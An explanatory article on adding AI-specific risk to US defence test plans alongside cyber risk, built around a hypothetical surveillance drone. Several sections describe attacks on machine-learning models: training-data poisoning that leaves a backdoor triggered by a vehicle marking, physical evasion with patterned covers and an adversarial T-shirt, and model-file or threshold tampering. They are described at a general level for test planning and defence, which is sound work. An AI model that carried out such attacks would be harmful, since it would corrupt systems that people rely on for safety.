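# AI-specific risk and cyber risk in defence test and evaluation plans

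## How defence systems are tested and where cyber risk enters

Test and evaluation means measuring what a military system does (test) and judging what the results mean for its use (evaluation). Armed forces do this for most of what they buy, from aircraft to business software, following a written plan that a programme starts drafting long before the equipment reaches a unit. If a system depends on computers, as nearly all now do, the plan also has to address cyber risk, which is the risk to a mission from someone gaining access to, altering or disabling the system's computers, software or networks. A system that contains a trained AI model also carries AI-specific risk, which is the risk to a mission from the way the model learns and behaves, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, the model can give wrong answers even when nobody has broken into the system. Test plans have routinely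 covered cyber risk for years but began to address AI-specific risk much more recently.

The fullest public rules come from the US Department of Defense. It has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, so its name can differ between documents published a few months apart. Here, "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

### Developmental and operational test

Developmental test takes place during design and build, to find faults and inform the engineering. In operational test, real users operate the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it can do its mission. According to the National Academies committee study *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which examined the US Air Force, aircraft programmes have traditionally kept the two separate. A system that fails developmental test goes back to its designers. One that passes but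 then fails operational test returns to developmental test, where engineers check again whether it meets its specifications and the contract. A system that passes both can be fielded. The service then declares an initial operating capability and, often several years later, a full one, which marks the end of testing. The committee concluded that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but does not work for software and AI.

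*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing in the US Department of Defense, requires dedicated operational events, but it also tells operational testers to use developmental events where they can and to introduce realistic conditions early, while a redesign is still affordable. Operational testers report on effectiveness (whether a unit equipped with the system can accomplish its mission), suitability (whether the unit can keep the system working in the field), survivability and, for weapons, lethality. The main test must use trained operators, equipment representative of what the factory will deliver, and the threats the system would face in real operations, including cyberattack. The contractor's staff may take part only to the extent that they would support the system in real operations.

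The kind of operational test depends on the decision it informs. An early operational assessment, which may be little more than an analysis of design documents and early test data, warns the programme manager of risks. An operational assessment can use pre-production equipment and supports interim decisions, including early fielding in a single theatre. The most important kind is initial operational test and evaluation. Major weapon programmes need it before the decision on full-rate production, and software programmes need it before full deployment. Follow-on test comes later, when the developer has modified the system, its performance has slipped, or the mission or the threat has changed. The instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on test of systems that will keep evolving, and gives AI-enabled systems (those with at least one AI component) as an example. Rapid prototyping and rapid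 fielding programmes have their own variant, the operational demonstration.

### The test plan

A test plan, which the Pentagon calls a test and evaluation master plan or strategy, governs a programme's testing. The programme manager charters an integrated test team, which writes the plan. The team includes users, intelligence staff, safety officers and the operational test agency, the government body that will run the operational tests. Specialists in fields such as cyber, AI and statistics join as the system requires. The plan records what the manager and the team have agreed about the focus, scope and resources of testing.

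Under the instruction, a plan describes test objectives and methods, deliverables, responsible organisations, timelines, limitations, cost and resources. It also includes an "integrated decision support key", which lists the data needed for each acquisition decision and the tests that will supply them. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), gives the procedures for writing the operational part. The team decides how much testing to do partly through a mission-based risk assessment, which ranks risks by their effect on the mission. Planning starts with the programme, alongside the acquisition strategy, so that testers can still influence the requirements and the contract. Testers who join after the contract is signed have little leverage to obtain data or access that it left out.

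For each operational test, the test agency writes an event plan that sits below the test plan. Each event plan covers at least the event's purpose, schedule, location and resources, the data testers need and how they will collect them, and the limitations they expect. For programmes under central oversight, a test does not count as complete if required data are missing or were never collected, unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation waives the requirement.

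The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's principal adviser on operational test and publishes a list of programmes under oversight. A programme can be listed because of its cost, because Congress or the Pentagon takes a close interest in it, or because it provides a critical capability. For programmes listed for operational test, the Director approves both the test plan and the event plans, and no operational test may begin before that approval. The final version of a plan is due at least 30 calendar days before the test or decision. After the test, the Director reports independently to the Secretary's office, the official who takes the acquisition decision and the defence committees of Congress. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental part of the test plan for one category of large programmes and advises on it for the others under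 oversight.

### Authorisation and cyber testing

A defence programme addresses cyber risk through two parallel processes. One is the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon uses to decide whether a system may operate and connect to its networks. It is based on documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US civilian standards body. A policy chart hosted by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, lists these documents alongside a separate instruction for national security systems.

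After some preparation, the programme categorises the system by how much harm would follow if someone read its information, altered it or made it unavailable. The category determines which security controls the system needs. These are safeguards such as encryption of a data link, a login that needs two forms of proof, or a log of who changed what. The developers implement the controls and an assessor checks them. The results, with a plan for fixing remaining weaknesses, go to the authorising official, who accepts the cyber risk of operating the system and grants its authorisation. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. An authorisation can be full, conditional or interim, and the interim form permits only testing. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to this framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, but its cyber test manual of February 2026 still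 uses the existing one.

The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) governs cyber testing, the other process at the developmental stage. Specialists probe and attack the system. The contractor tests first, with government staff at least observing, and then the government runs its own tests. The testers must be independent of the developers. In cooperative testing, they look for weaknesses with people who know the system. In adversarial testing, they use real opponents' known techniques to try to disrupt the mission while the system's defenders try to stop them. Some events combine the two ("purple team testing"), and the manual warns planners to keep the activities from interfering with each other. Developers fix the problems found, and the testers try again.

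Specialists cannot attack every part of a system, so they have to choose. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a briefing by a Pentagon official responsible for cyber developmental test, works through this choice for a fictional emergency-vehicle system. Each entry point gets a score from 1 to 5 for technical feasibility and another for threat, based on intelligence about adversaries' skill. The USB ports on the terminals score 4 for threat but only 1 for feasibility, because they are disabled and filled with epoxy. The vendors' supply chains score 5 on both, and compromised software patches are among the first testing priorities.

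Red teams, which play the adversary, do some of this work. The Pentagon certifies its cyber red teams under a separate instruction, but testing on a closed range, cut off from live networks, requires neither a certified team nor an authorisation.

An assessor under the framework checks whether the required controls are in place and working, while a cyber tester examines what an attacker could do to the mission despite them. A system with every required control can still fail when someone exploits several small weaknesses together, and the Department of War manual requires testers to examine such combinations. The manual explicitly states that the framework does not replace testing. Cyber developmental test must come before every authorisation decision, and the programme manager must give the authorising official all current results. The system must then complete its assessment under the framework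 before the final readiness review for operational test. Operational test includes cyberattack among its realistic conditions, and the unit's cyber defenders take part.

### How a supervised model is trained and used

Programmers write the rules for conventional software, whereas a supervised model gets its rules from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model an example, compares its output with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples, usually many times. Developers normally freeze the parameters after training, and the model then applies them to new inputs. A model that finds objects in images typically returns a location, a label and a score for each object, and the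 designers choose the score above which the system shows a detection to the user.

A trained model's logic comes from patterns in its training data, so nobody can inspect it line by line as they could a programmer's rules. Training also involves chance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational test of AI-enabled systems, notes that the same training data can produce different models on different runs. The manual concentrates on supervised learning and leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

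The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the training dataset. They use a validation dataset, drawn from the same population, to check how well the model is learning and to tune its settings. Developers and testers share a test dataset for measuring the finished model, so that both measure the same thing. The developers never see the independent test dataset, which has no examples in common with the other sets and deliberately includes conditions unlike those in training. Keeping it separate rules out good results that come only from having already seen the test data.

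In a fielded system, a sensor supplies the model's input, other software prepares that input and passes on the output, and a person or another machine acts on the output. The AI component is the model together with the data and software that feed it and carry its output. It has to run on whatever computer fits the platform, and the National Academies committee noted that size, weight and power are limited on military aircraft. Engineers may therefore compress the model or convert it to another format. Either change can alter the model's behaviour, so the manual tells evaluators to consider the effect. The manual also calls for operational testing of the model as integrated with the rest of the system, regardless of how the model scored by itself in the laboratory.

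Users of a fielded AI system never see the system that supports it, which consists of people who label data, stores of recorded sensor data, computers for retraining, and a route for sending out new versions. Commercial versions of this supporting system often rely on a constant, fast connection, which the committee did not expect forward units to have in a crisis.

### An example system

The example here is a hypothetical small surveillance drone that carries a video camera and no weapons. A supervised model on its onboard computer examines the video and flags objects it classifies as military vehicles. The drone sends the video and flags by radio to a ground station, where a human analyst reviews each flag and decides whether to report it. The contractor trained the model on labelled aerial footage and occasionally supplies an updated version, which a technician loads from a maintenance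 laptop.

In developmental test, engineers would run the model on footage not used in training and count how many vehicles it found, how many it missed and how often it wrongly flagged other objects, such as tractors. Operational testers would give the drone to a trained unit on exercise and see whether its analysts reported the right vehicles in time to be useful. The assessor under the Risk Management Framework would check, among other things, the encryption on the radio link and the accounts on the ground station. Cyber testers would try to take over the link, or to gain access to the laptop and change the update file.

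### The governing US documents

Pentagon programmes must follow instructions and manuals, while guidebooks are advisory. The main instructions were all still in force in early September 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, then included the operational test instruction, the 2022 Risk Management Framework instruction and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), the older general instruction on which the developmental testing rules are based. As of July 2026, the Department of War's separate list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no changes to the AI manual.

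Based on that list, a draft manual on cyber developmental test, numbered 5000.UY, was almost certainly issued as Manual 5000.103. In July 2025 Standard described the draft as awaiting the signature of Under Secretary Emil Michael, and in February 2026 he approved Manual 5000.103, which has the same title and comes from the same office. The operational test instruction refers readers to a manual 5000.97 for AI-enabled systems, but the AI manual was issued as 5000.101, and the 5000.97 now in force is an instruction on digital engineering.

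Guidebooks are harder to track because the two lists do not include them. As of June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no replacement for the developmental test guidebook on AI. The Cyber Developmental Test Guidebook is older than the manual it supports. Its online appendix on AI-enabled systems was due in August 2025.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
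|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Instruction 5000.89 (November 2020) | Test and evaluation in general | In force, September 2026 |
| Department of Defense, Instruction 5000.98 (December 2024) | Operational test, and live fire test of survivability and lethality | In force, September 2026 |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.100 (December 2024) | Operational and live fire content of the test plan | In force, July 2026 |
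| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Operational and live fire test of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | In force and unchanged, July 2026 |
| Department of War, Manual 5000.103 (February 2026) | Cyber developmental test | In force, July 2026; apparently the former draft 5000.UY |
| Instruction 8510.01 (July 2022) | Risk Management Framework | In force, September 2026 |
| Developmental test guidebook for AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Advice on developmental test of AI | No replacement logged by June 2026 |
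| Cyber Developmental Test Guidebook, version 3 (June 2025) | Advice on planning, running and reporting cyber developmental test | Published; current status unconfirmed |
| Cyber Operational Test Guidebook (February 2025) | Advice on cyber testing within operational test | Current status unconfirmed |
| AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide (July 2025) | Advice on adapting cyber risk management to AI systems | Current status unconfirmed |

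## Why an AI component is a separate source of risk

Suppose the example drone has passed every cyber test. Testers did not break the encryption on its radio link or get into the ground station, and an alarm went off when they tried to change the update file. A unit then takes the drone on a winter exercise and finds that the model misses many vehicles, because the contractor trained it on summer footage. The cyber results are still correct, because the drone is running exactly the model the contractor delivered, and that model already had the fault.

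Cyber testers look for ways an attacker could disrupt a system, so they may not notice that it gives wrong answers when nobody interferes with it. But conventional software can have built-in faults too, and developmental testers have always looked for them. A separate category for AI risk is therefore justified only if ordinary software testing would also miss too many of a model's faults.

### What ordinary testing assumes

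The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, gives five reasons to expect an AI component to be a separate source of risk. According to the guidebook, trained models make it difficult to do three things that comprehensive testing of a complicated system requires: describe the conditions in which the system will operate, estimate its performance between the points tested, and extend the results beyond those points.

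AI components are a separate source of risk partly because their outputs are unpredictable. An aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly with speed and altitude, and engineers know from physics where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. Testers can therefore fly a limited number of points and estimate the results in between. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where performance will suddenly change. Errors often follow no predictable statistical distribution, and a model can fail badly between two conditions in which it did well. Design of experiments, the usual statistical method for choosing test points, therefore tends to make a model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To measure the worst case, testers search for failures, using each test result to choose the next input.

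Models can also be sensitive to very small changes in input, which the guidebook calls brittleness. Testers normally repeat a test to confirm a fault or a repair, which assumes that they can recreate the original conditions. But if the drone flew past the same truck twice, at the same height and time of day, the two videos would still differ slightly in light, angle and sensor noise, and those differences may be enough to change the model's output. A tester who sees the model miss a truck may therefore be unable to reproduce the miss, whereas a cyber tester who finds an open port can usually write down the steps for finding it again.

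AI models are opaque, so an engineer may not be able to trace a wrong output to its cause. A model can't be read like a program, and its parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the problem it solves. A model can therefore pass its tests for a bad reason. For example, if every vehicle in the test footage was on a road, a model that partly relied on roads to detect vehicles would score well and then miss vehicles parked in a field. Some tools estimate which parts of an input most influenced the output, and mathematicians can prove certain properties of small networks. The guidebook mentions a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons (basic computing units), but large language models are orders of magnitude bigger.

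The number of parameters in an AI model makes test coverage difficult. Conventional software also accepts more inputs than anyone could test, but testers can read the code to find which inputs it handles in the same way, then try a few from each group. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and nobody can work out such groups by reading them. Testers then have no clear point at which they have tested enough, and they have to sample the possible inputs more densely, which costs more.

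An AI component's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code, so controlling the code is not enough to control the behaviour. Two drones could run identical code and make different mistakes because the contractor trained one model on more desert footage. Each retraining also changes performance, and developers generally cannot predict how or by how much. Testers can therefore be confident in a result only for the version they tested, and a code review cannot establish that the next version is equally good.

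This last reason is the strongest one for treating an AI component separately. Choosing a different set of training photographs can introduce new faults into an AI component, and conventional programs do not normally acquire faults this way. Some of the other differences are matters of degree, since large conventional programs can also be hard to understand and impossible to test exhaustively.

### Six failures of the example system

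It helps to sort failures by whether an attacker caused them and by whether the fault lies in the computing infrastructure (the hardware, software, files and links around the model) or in the behaviour the model learned.

| | Attacker | No attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault in the computing infrastructure** | Someone uses the maintenance laptop to replace the model file. Someone raises the detection threshold, so that few flags reach the analyst. | The onboard computer overheats and skips video frames. |
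| **Fault in learned behaviour** | Vehicle crews fit patterned covers that cause the model to classify trucks as something else. Someone plants images in the training data that teach the model to ignore vehicles with a certain marking. | The model misses vehicles in snow because the contractor trained it on summer footage. |

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) lists replacing the model file and altering a threshold among the simple ways to subvert a model. An attacker needs access to the right file but no particular skill in AI.

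Vulnerability scans and security controls are most useful against these two failures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes scans that look for known vulnerabilities, including those in the public catalogue of software flaws, and lists controls such as code review and integrity checks on software and models. An integrity check should reveal that someone has replaced the model file, and configuration controls should prevent or record the change of threshold. Scans and controls are less useful for the overheating computer. Some controls protect a system's availability, but engineers would normally find this fault in environmental testing.

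Cyber security measures only partly protect against an attack like the planted images, which is known as poisoning. Controls on who can alter the training data and checks on suppliers make it harder. But if the contractor took images from a public collection, the attacker may not have had to break into anything. An ordinary scan of the finished system would not reveal the problem, since the software would be free of known flaws.

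Scans and access controls do nothing against the patterned covers or the snow. The guide lists bias and drift (a change over time that can make a model less accurate) among the threats to a model in service. It also calls for tests of the model's performance but does not set the standard the model must meet. Authorising officials are not responsible for model performance, although performance results should inform their decisions. If a programme relied on scans and controls alone, its drone could receive an authorisation without anyone being accountable for the vehicles it misses in winter.

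### The case for extending cyber testing instead

A programme could respond by adding the model to its cyber testing without creating a new category. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the committee's Air Force study, gives good arguments for this. The committee judged that the most likely risks to an AI-enabled system come through cyber access to its data, model, software or output. It also found that existing research on attacks assumed unrestricted access to the model, which the normal protections on deployed Air Force systems would probably prevent.

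The committee also recommended "zero trust" for all the Air Force's AI-enabled systems. Under this approach, the identity and permissions of users, devices and software must be verified continually, even inside the network. The committee judged that, if applied properly throughout a system's life, zero trust would cover "much, if not all" of the AI attack surface (all the points where an attacker could affect the system).

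Poisoning is another reason to concentrate on access and spend heavily on keeping attackers away from the data. It can leave a backdoor in a model, which behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as the marking on the vehicles in the table. The committee considered it intractable to test for every possible trigger, so even an extensive programme of model testing could miss a backdoor.

Some official guidance on AI builds on existing cyber documents. An AI appendix is planned for the Cyber Developmental Test Guidebook, and NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards body, adapts a general cyber framework to AI systems. For operational test, however, the Department of Defense chose a separate AI manual.

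Evasion through the sensor is a serious problem for the cyber-only approach. The vehicle crews can use the patterned covers without access to any network, because the drone's own camera captures the misleading input. The National Academies committee accepted that camouflage, concealment and deception could succeed despite strong cyber defences. It also noted that attacks developed on one model can transfer to another. An opponent could build a vehicle detector from public images, design a pattern that defeats it and try the same pattern against the drone. This considerably weakens the committee's finding about access, since the opponent would not need access to the drone's model. Zero trust could confirm that the video came from the right camera, but this would not prevent the attack, because the camera would be accurately recording a disguised truck.

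Smith and colleagues describe a physical evasion attack in which the pattern printed on a T-shirt hid its wearer from software designed to detect people. Such demonstrations do not establish how well a patterned cover would work against a moving drone at a distance. The committee warned that the benchmark datasets used in research are inadequate for simulating operational attacks. Testers therefore have to find out how large the risk is for a particular system by attacking its model as an opponent would.

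Failures with no attacker are even harder to fit into cyber testing. The National Academies chapter gives the example of a model that becomes inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from those conditions. Dirt on a sensor can gradually degrade performance, and even an update to the sensor's software can change the input enough to matter. Models also cannot reliably detect inputs unlike their training data, so the drone might give its analyst no warning. Better access control would not prevent any of these failures. The committee's reasons for putting cyber access first concern the routes open to an adversary, so they support a ranking of attacks but do little to show whether an attack is more likely than bad weather.

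The committee proposed to rely on more than cyber testing. It wanted red teams to study both adversaries who get through the cyber defences and adversaries who use only camouflage, concealment and denial. It also regarded performance tests on withheld data as a defence against some attacks, because an attack that generally degrades the model will lower its score.

### Sandia's three axes

Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, propose assessing an AI component along three axes. The first covers cyber weaknesses around the model, in its files, settings, software libraries and data pipeline. The second covers performance gaps, including data that do not represent the conditions of use. The third covers adversarial weaknesses, such as susceptibility to evasion, poisoning or model theft. They assume that the whole system undergoes a full cyber assessment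 alongside this work, and they want machine-learning specialists on a team independent of the developers.

The scheme fits the table well. The replaced file and the altered threshold fall under its cyber axis, the snow under its performance axis, and the patterned covers and planted images under its adversarial axis. The overheating computer still belongs under ordinary engineering tests.

The most useful part of the proposal for a test planner is its list of what each kind of assessment needs. Smith and colleagues rate the data used to train and evaluate the model as low priority for checking the infrastructure but critical for the other two axes, meaning that assessors cannot do the work satisfactorily without them. A team that planned only an infrastructure check could therefore reasonably decide not to request either dataset, and later find that it could not assess the model properly.

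Some of the ratings are unconvincing. Smith and colleagues rate the operational environment as critical for the infrastructure check but a low priority for performance, even though they also want assessors to compare the training data with data from the place of use. They offer the scheme as a starting point, and it is stronger evidence that the three kinds of work need different resources than that these priorities are right for every system.

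### When a separate category is worth the cost

The extra work is expensive. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, programmes should expect more rounds of testing, and should keep test teams and equipment after fielding, when they might otherwise let them go. A programme should not take on this work just because a supplier calls a product AI.

The five reasons apply to components that learn their behaviour from data. The guidebook excludes systems whose only AI is rules written by people, such as expert systems and conventional grammar checkers, and treats them as "just software" for testing purposes. If the drone's route planner followed written rules, for example, standard software and cyber tests would be enough.

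The value of treating a learned component separately depends on what happens when it is wrong. If the ground station used a small model to sort maintenance photographs into folders, a few cases in the ordinary software tests would be enough, because a technician would probably notice a misplaced photograph and the mission would not suffer. The vehicle detector needs separate treatment even though a human analyst reviews its output. The analyst can reject a wrongly flagged tractor, but a vehicle that the model misses produces no flag and may go unreported unless the analyst happens to spot it in the video.

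Designers can sometimes reduce the risk by adding a monitor that switches to a simpler, more dependable method when the model looks unreliable. The system still needs AI-specific testing, because testers have to check that the monitor recognises the model's failures and switches in time, and that the simpler method is good enough for the mission.

Treating AI risk as a separate category does not require a separate team or test event for everything. Cyber testers can find out whether someone could use the maintenance laptop to replace the model, and AI testers can measure how many vehicles the drone would then miss. The vehicle detector needs its own entry in the test plan mainly so that the programme asks for the training data while it is still negotiating the contract, and so that someone is responsible for the winter problem even though no attacker is involved.

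## Assessing AI risk and cyber risk against the same mission

A programme rarely has time to test for everything, so it may have to decide whether the drone's failures in snow matter more than the chance of someone planting images in its training data. The two are hard to compare directly because the first is measured as a miss rate and the second is a weakness that an attacker may never exploit. A mission-based risk assessment makes them comparable by rating each by the harm it would do to the mission. The Pentagon has a detailed procedure for assessing mission risk from cyber causes but only a brief requirement for the broader assessment, so the practical course is to start with the cyber procedure and extend it.

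### From mission to test priority

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103, 2026) sets the minimum content of a mission-based cyber risk assessment. The programme's cyber working group, which includes testers, engineers, operators and intelligence staff, carries out the assessment and repeats it as the design and the threat change.

The group first breaks the mission into tasks, identifies the critical ones, and traces which parts of the system support them, such as a controller or a database. Next it maps the attack surface, including ports, radio links, suppliers and the people who handle the system. Intelligence staff add what they know of adversaries' means, opportunities and motives. The group also needs earlier test results, the incident response plan and a list of known vulnerabilities.

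The group uses this material to work out attack paths, the sequences of steps from an entry point to a critical function. For each path, it estimates what the mission would lose in a chosen scenario. The report describes the attacks in detail, ranks the potential vulnerabilities by priority, and recommends fixes and tests. Under the manual, the results must "inform, and not limit" later testing. Testers check the findings and also look for vulnerabilities the group missed.

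The manual requires some form of wargame, and the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes a common one. An operational team talks through a realistic mission while an opposing team tries to stop it with cyber attacks, and a leadership team runs the exercise. Afterwards, the participants record each attack in a table, along with its effect on the mission, its likelihood and possible mitigations. They usually plot the results on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact. The exercise does not need a detailed design, so a programme can hold it very early.

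The opposing team looks for the targets an adversary could attack to the greatest effect, which may differ from those analysts think a particular adversary plans to attack. It aims for a representative set of plausible attacks rather than a complete list. To save time, the group can assume a highly capable adversary with expert knowledge of the system. This assumption affects any comparison with causes such as snow, because it removes most of the uncertainty about whether an attack would happen.

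### The Emergency Enterprise System

Standard's briefing uses a fictional emergency-vehicle system, the Emergency Enterprise System, to show how the steps connect. The system's three missions are to provide communications, manage the vehicle fleet and manage emergency response. A cloud service processes the data, a gateway in each vehicle handles its communications, and crews use a terminal. The data that most need protection from tampering include each vehicle's location and condition, and the software updates.

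One access path runs from the vehicle's CAN bus, the internal network linking its electronics, through an Ethernet port into the gateway. Its technical rating is 4 out of 5. The bus cannot check where a message came from, so it accepts any message in a valid format. The raters did not give it a 5 because an attacker would need either physical access or more sophisticated remote techniques. The threat rating is 5 because the fictional intelligence reports describe an adversary highly skilled at attacking this kind of bus.

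In the sample finding, an attacker uses the gateway's Ethernet port to cut off navigation data, so the crew's terminal no longer shows live locations. The briefing rates the impact on the fleet-management mission as high. The test priorities include how the system works when compromised, whether it can isolate the damage and how it recovers.

In one planned test, engineers simulate attacks through the CAN bus, measure whether the system detects and isolates them, and check that the gateway switches to a limited mode. The test's target is to start this mode in under 5 seconds, but the corresponding requirement allows 60. A real programme would have to decide which limit the system must meet to pass.

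The case is a good model for tracing a test back to a mission. However, its fictional system has no AI component and its access paths all begin with an attacker, so the case gives no guidance on handling a cause such as snow.

### What the rules require for AI causes

The cyber manual's checklist for mapping the attack surface includes AI. It lists three kinds of attack for planners to consider: poisoning, altering analytical output, and extraction, which means recovering a model or information about its training data.

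A cyber working group could probably leave a model's poor performance in snow out of its assessment and still comply with the Department of War manual. The assessment must focus on "cyberspace threats", which include unintended events only if they do harm through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service, and snow does none of these things. Some of the manual's other definitions are broader, though. A "cyberspace event" can be a system fault, and the assessment must cover faults as well as exploits, so a planner could reasonably argue that poor performance in snow is a fault that belongs in it.

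Appendix M of the Cyber Developmental Test Guidebook, which covers AI and was due in August 2025, might have settled the matter. Searches for it by name turn up no copy, and it is unclear whether the Department of War released it. The guidebook had reached version 3.1 by March 2026. The department's web page on cyber developmental test, *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, describes the mission-based assessment without mentioning AI.

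The Department of Defense's AI manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires a mission-based risk assessment to inform the test plan. It does not define the term or give a procedure for the assessment.

| | Cyber assessment (Manual 5000.103) | Broader assessment (Manual 5000.101) |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes** | Cyber effects on the system | No limit to cyber causes |
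| **What is at risk** | Operational missions | Users, test objectives, the acquisition programme and military operations |
| **Method** | Minimum inputs, activities and outputs, including a wargame | None given |
| **Main use** | Choosing and ranking cyber tests | Setting the scope of operational and live fire test, and the timing of readiness reviews |

The AI manual also calls for quantifying risks where possible. This is easier for many AI failures than for attacks, because testers can measure how often a model misses vehicles in snow but not how often an adversary will try to poison it.

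A single assessment with a shared list of causes is better than two separate ones, because the same fix may reduce several risks and the same evidence may be relevant to both AI and cyber risk. Two separate assessments could also meet both requirements. The cyber working group can already include AI specialists, so a programme does not need a new body for the combined assessment.

### Extending the steps to AI causes

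For the example drone, the mission is to report enemy vehicles in time for the unit to act. The critical functions are capturing the video, detecting and flagging vehicles in it, sending the flags by radio and reviewing them. Assessing AI risk alongside cyber risk does not change the mission or these functions. It changes the next step, where the group has to list conditions that could cause a failure as well as routes an attacker could take.

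| Step | Planted images | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical function affected** | Detection by the model | Detection by the model |
| **Route or condition** | The store of footage used for retraining | Scenes unlike the training footage |
| **Evidence of likelihood** | Intelligence on adversaries and tests of the store's defences | Weather records for the area and season |
| **Effect on the mission** | Vehicles with the attacker's marking go unreported | Vehicles of all kinds go unreported |
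| **Possible test** | Try to get into the store, and see whether data checks find harmless planted images | Fly the drone over vehicles in snow, or run the model on winter footage |

The wargame also needs a small change, because no player introduces changes in conditions, such as bad weather. The leadership team could announce during the mission that snow has fallen, or that a technician has fitted a new camera, and ask what the model would do. Someone who knows the training data must be there to answer. If the contractor's engineers do not know, the group has identified a condition to test.

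Discussion can't replace measurement for these causes, because a model's outputs are hard to predict. A team of experts can often work out what an open port would let an attacker do, but would struggle to predict that a model misses 30% of vehicles in snow rather than 10%.

### Snow and planted images in one calculation

To compare the two causes, the group needs a common measure of harm. For the drone, a sensible measure is the share of vehicles it passes that go unreported. All the figures that follow are invented.

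Suppose there is a 10% chance of snow when the drone passes a vehicle. In snow, the model misses 30% of the vehicles it would otherwise find, and the analyst fails to spot half of those in the video:

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5% of vehicles.

The 30% should include only the extra misses that snow causes. Otherwise the calculation overstates the effect of snow by including vehicles that the model would miss on a clear day.

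For the planted images, suppose an attacker wants the model to ignore vehicles with a certain marking. There is a 5% chance that the attacker gains access to the retraining store and a 50% chance that nobody detects the planted images. The retrained model then misses 80% of marked vehicles, and the analyst again fails to spot half of those:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.010, or 1.0% of marked vehicles.

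Different people supply these figures. AI testers can measure how often the model misses vehicles, and published poisoning experiments may help them choose a starting figure for marked vehicles. Operational testers can measure the analyst's performance. Cyber testers and intelligence staff have to estimate the chance of access, which is the least certain figure. A 1% chance lowers the result to 0.2% of marked vehicles, and a 20% chance raises it to 4%. The risk from planted images could therefore be well below or well above the risk from snow.

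The calculation also shows what each fix would achieve. The last column adds the two causes together for a marked vehicle, which is exposed to both.

| Fix | Figure changed | Snow | Planted images | Both, for marked vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Add winter footage to the training data | Model's misses in snow, from 30% to 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Restrict access to the retraining store | Chance of access, from 5% to 1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
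| Check new training data more thoroughly | Chance of missing planted images, from 50% to 25% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Have the analyst review more unflagged video | Analyst's misses, from 50% to 25% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 1.25% |

Extra analyst review is the best single fix for marked vehicles because it reduces the risks from both snow and planted images. A team looking only at snow would prefer the winter footage instead, and one looking only at planted images would restrict access to the store. This is a strong practical argument for assessing the two causes together. But the ranking depends on the invented figures, and extra review would take up analysts' time on every flight.

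A fix for one risk can also increase another. If the contractor buys winter footage from an outside supplier, the footage may solve the snow problem but give an attacker another way to plant images. The group would then have to raise its estimate of the attacker's access, which would offset some of the benefit.

### Similar averages, different losses

The losses would follow very different patterns despite their similar averages of 1.5% and 1.0%. In snow, the unit would fail to report 15% of the vehicles, but its commander can see that it is snowing and send a patrol to check. The planted images have a 97.5% chance of having no effect. In the remaining 2.5% of cases, the unit would fail to report 40% of marked vehicles in any weather, with no outward sign of trouble. The attacker would decide which vehicles carry the marking and when they move.

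This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the mission depends on noticing a convoy of three marked vehicles, and one report is enough to raise the alarm. If the system misses each vehicle independently, the chance that snow hides the whole convoy is 0.10 × 0.15³, or about 0.03%. The chance that the planted images hide it is 0.025 × 0.40³, or 0.16%, nearly five times as high. In practice, the misses would not be independent, because vehicles in a convoy appear in similar light and the same analyst watches them. This dependence would raise both figures and narrow the gap. If the system always missed either all three vehicles or none, snow would again be the larger risk.

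Opponents can also take advantage of snow. If they learned that the model performed badly in it, they could wait for a snowfall before moving. The 10% chance of snow would then be irrelevant, and the unit would fail to report about 15% of their vehicles. Whether a failure's cause involves an attacker still matters for choosing a fix, but it doesn't reliably show whether an opponent can choose when the failure happens.

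For each cause, a programme should therefore record the average loss, the loss when the cause is present, and whether an opponent can control when that happens. A commander who could tolerate a steady loss of 1.5% might not accept a small chance of missing the one convoy that matters.

### Objections to the numbers

Critics of risk scoring object to arithmetic on ordinal ratings such as those in the Emergency Enterprise System, where a 5 is higher than a 4 but the scale does not define by how much. Standard's briefing avoids this problem by listing the technical and threat ratings side by side instead of combining them. If a programme multiplied them, the disabled USB port would score 4 (1 × 4), the same as a path rated 2 on both scales, even though the briefing describes an attack through the port as impossible.

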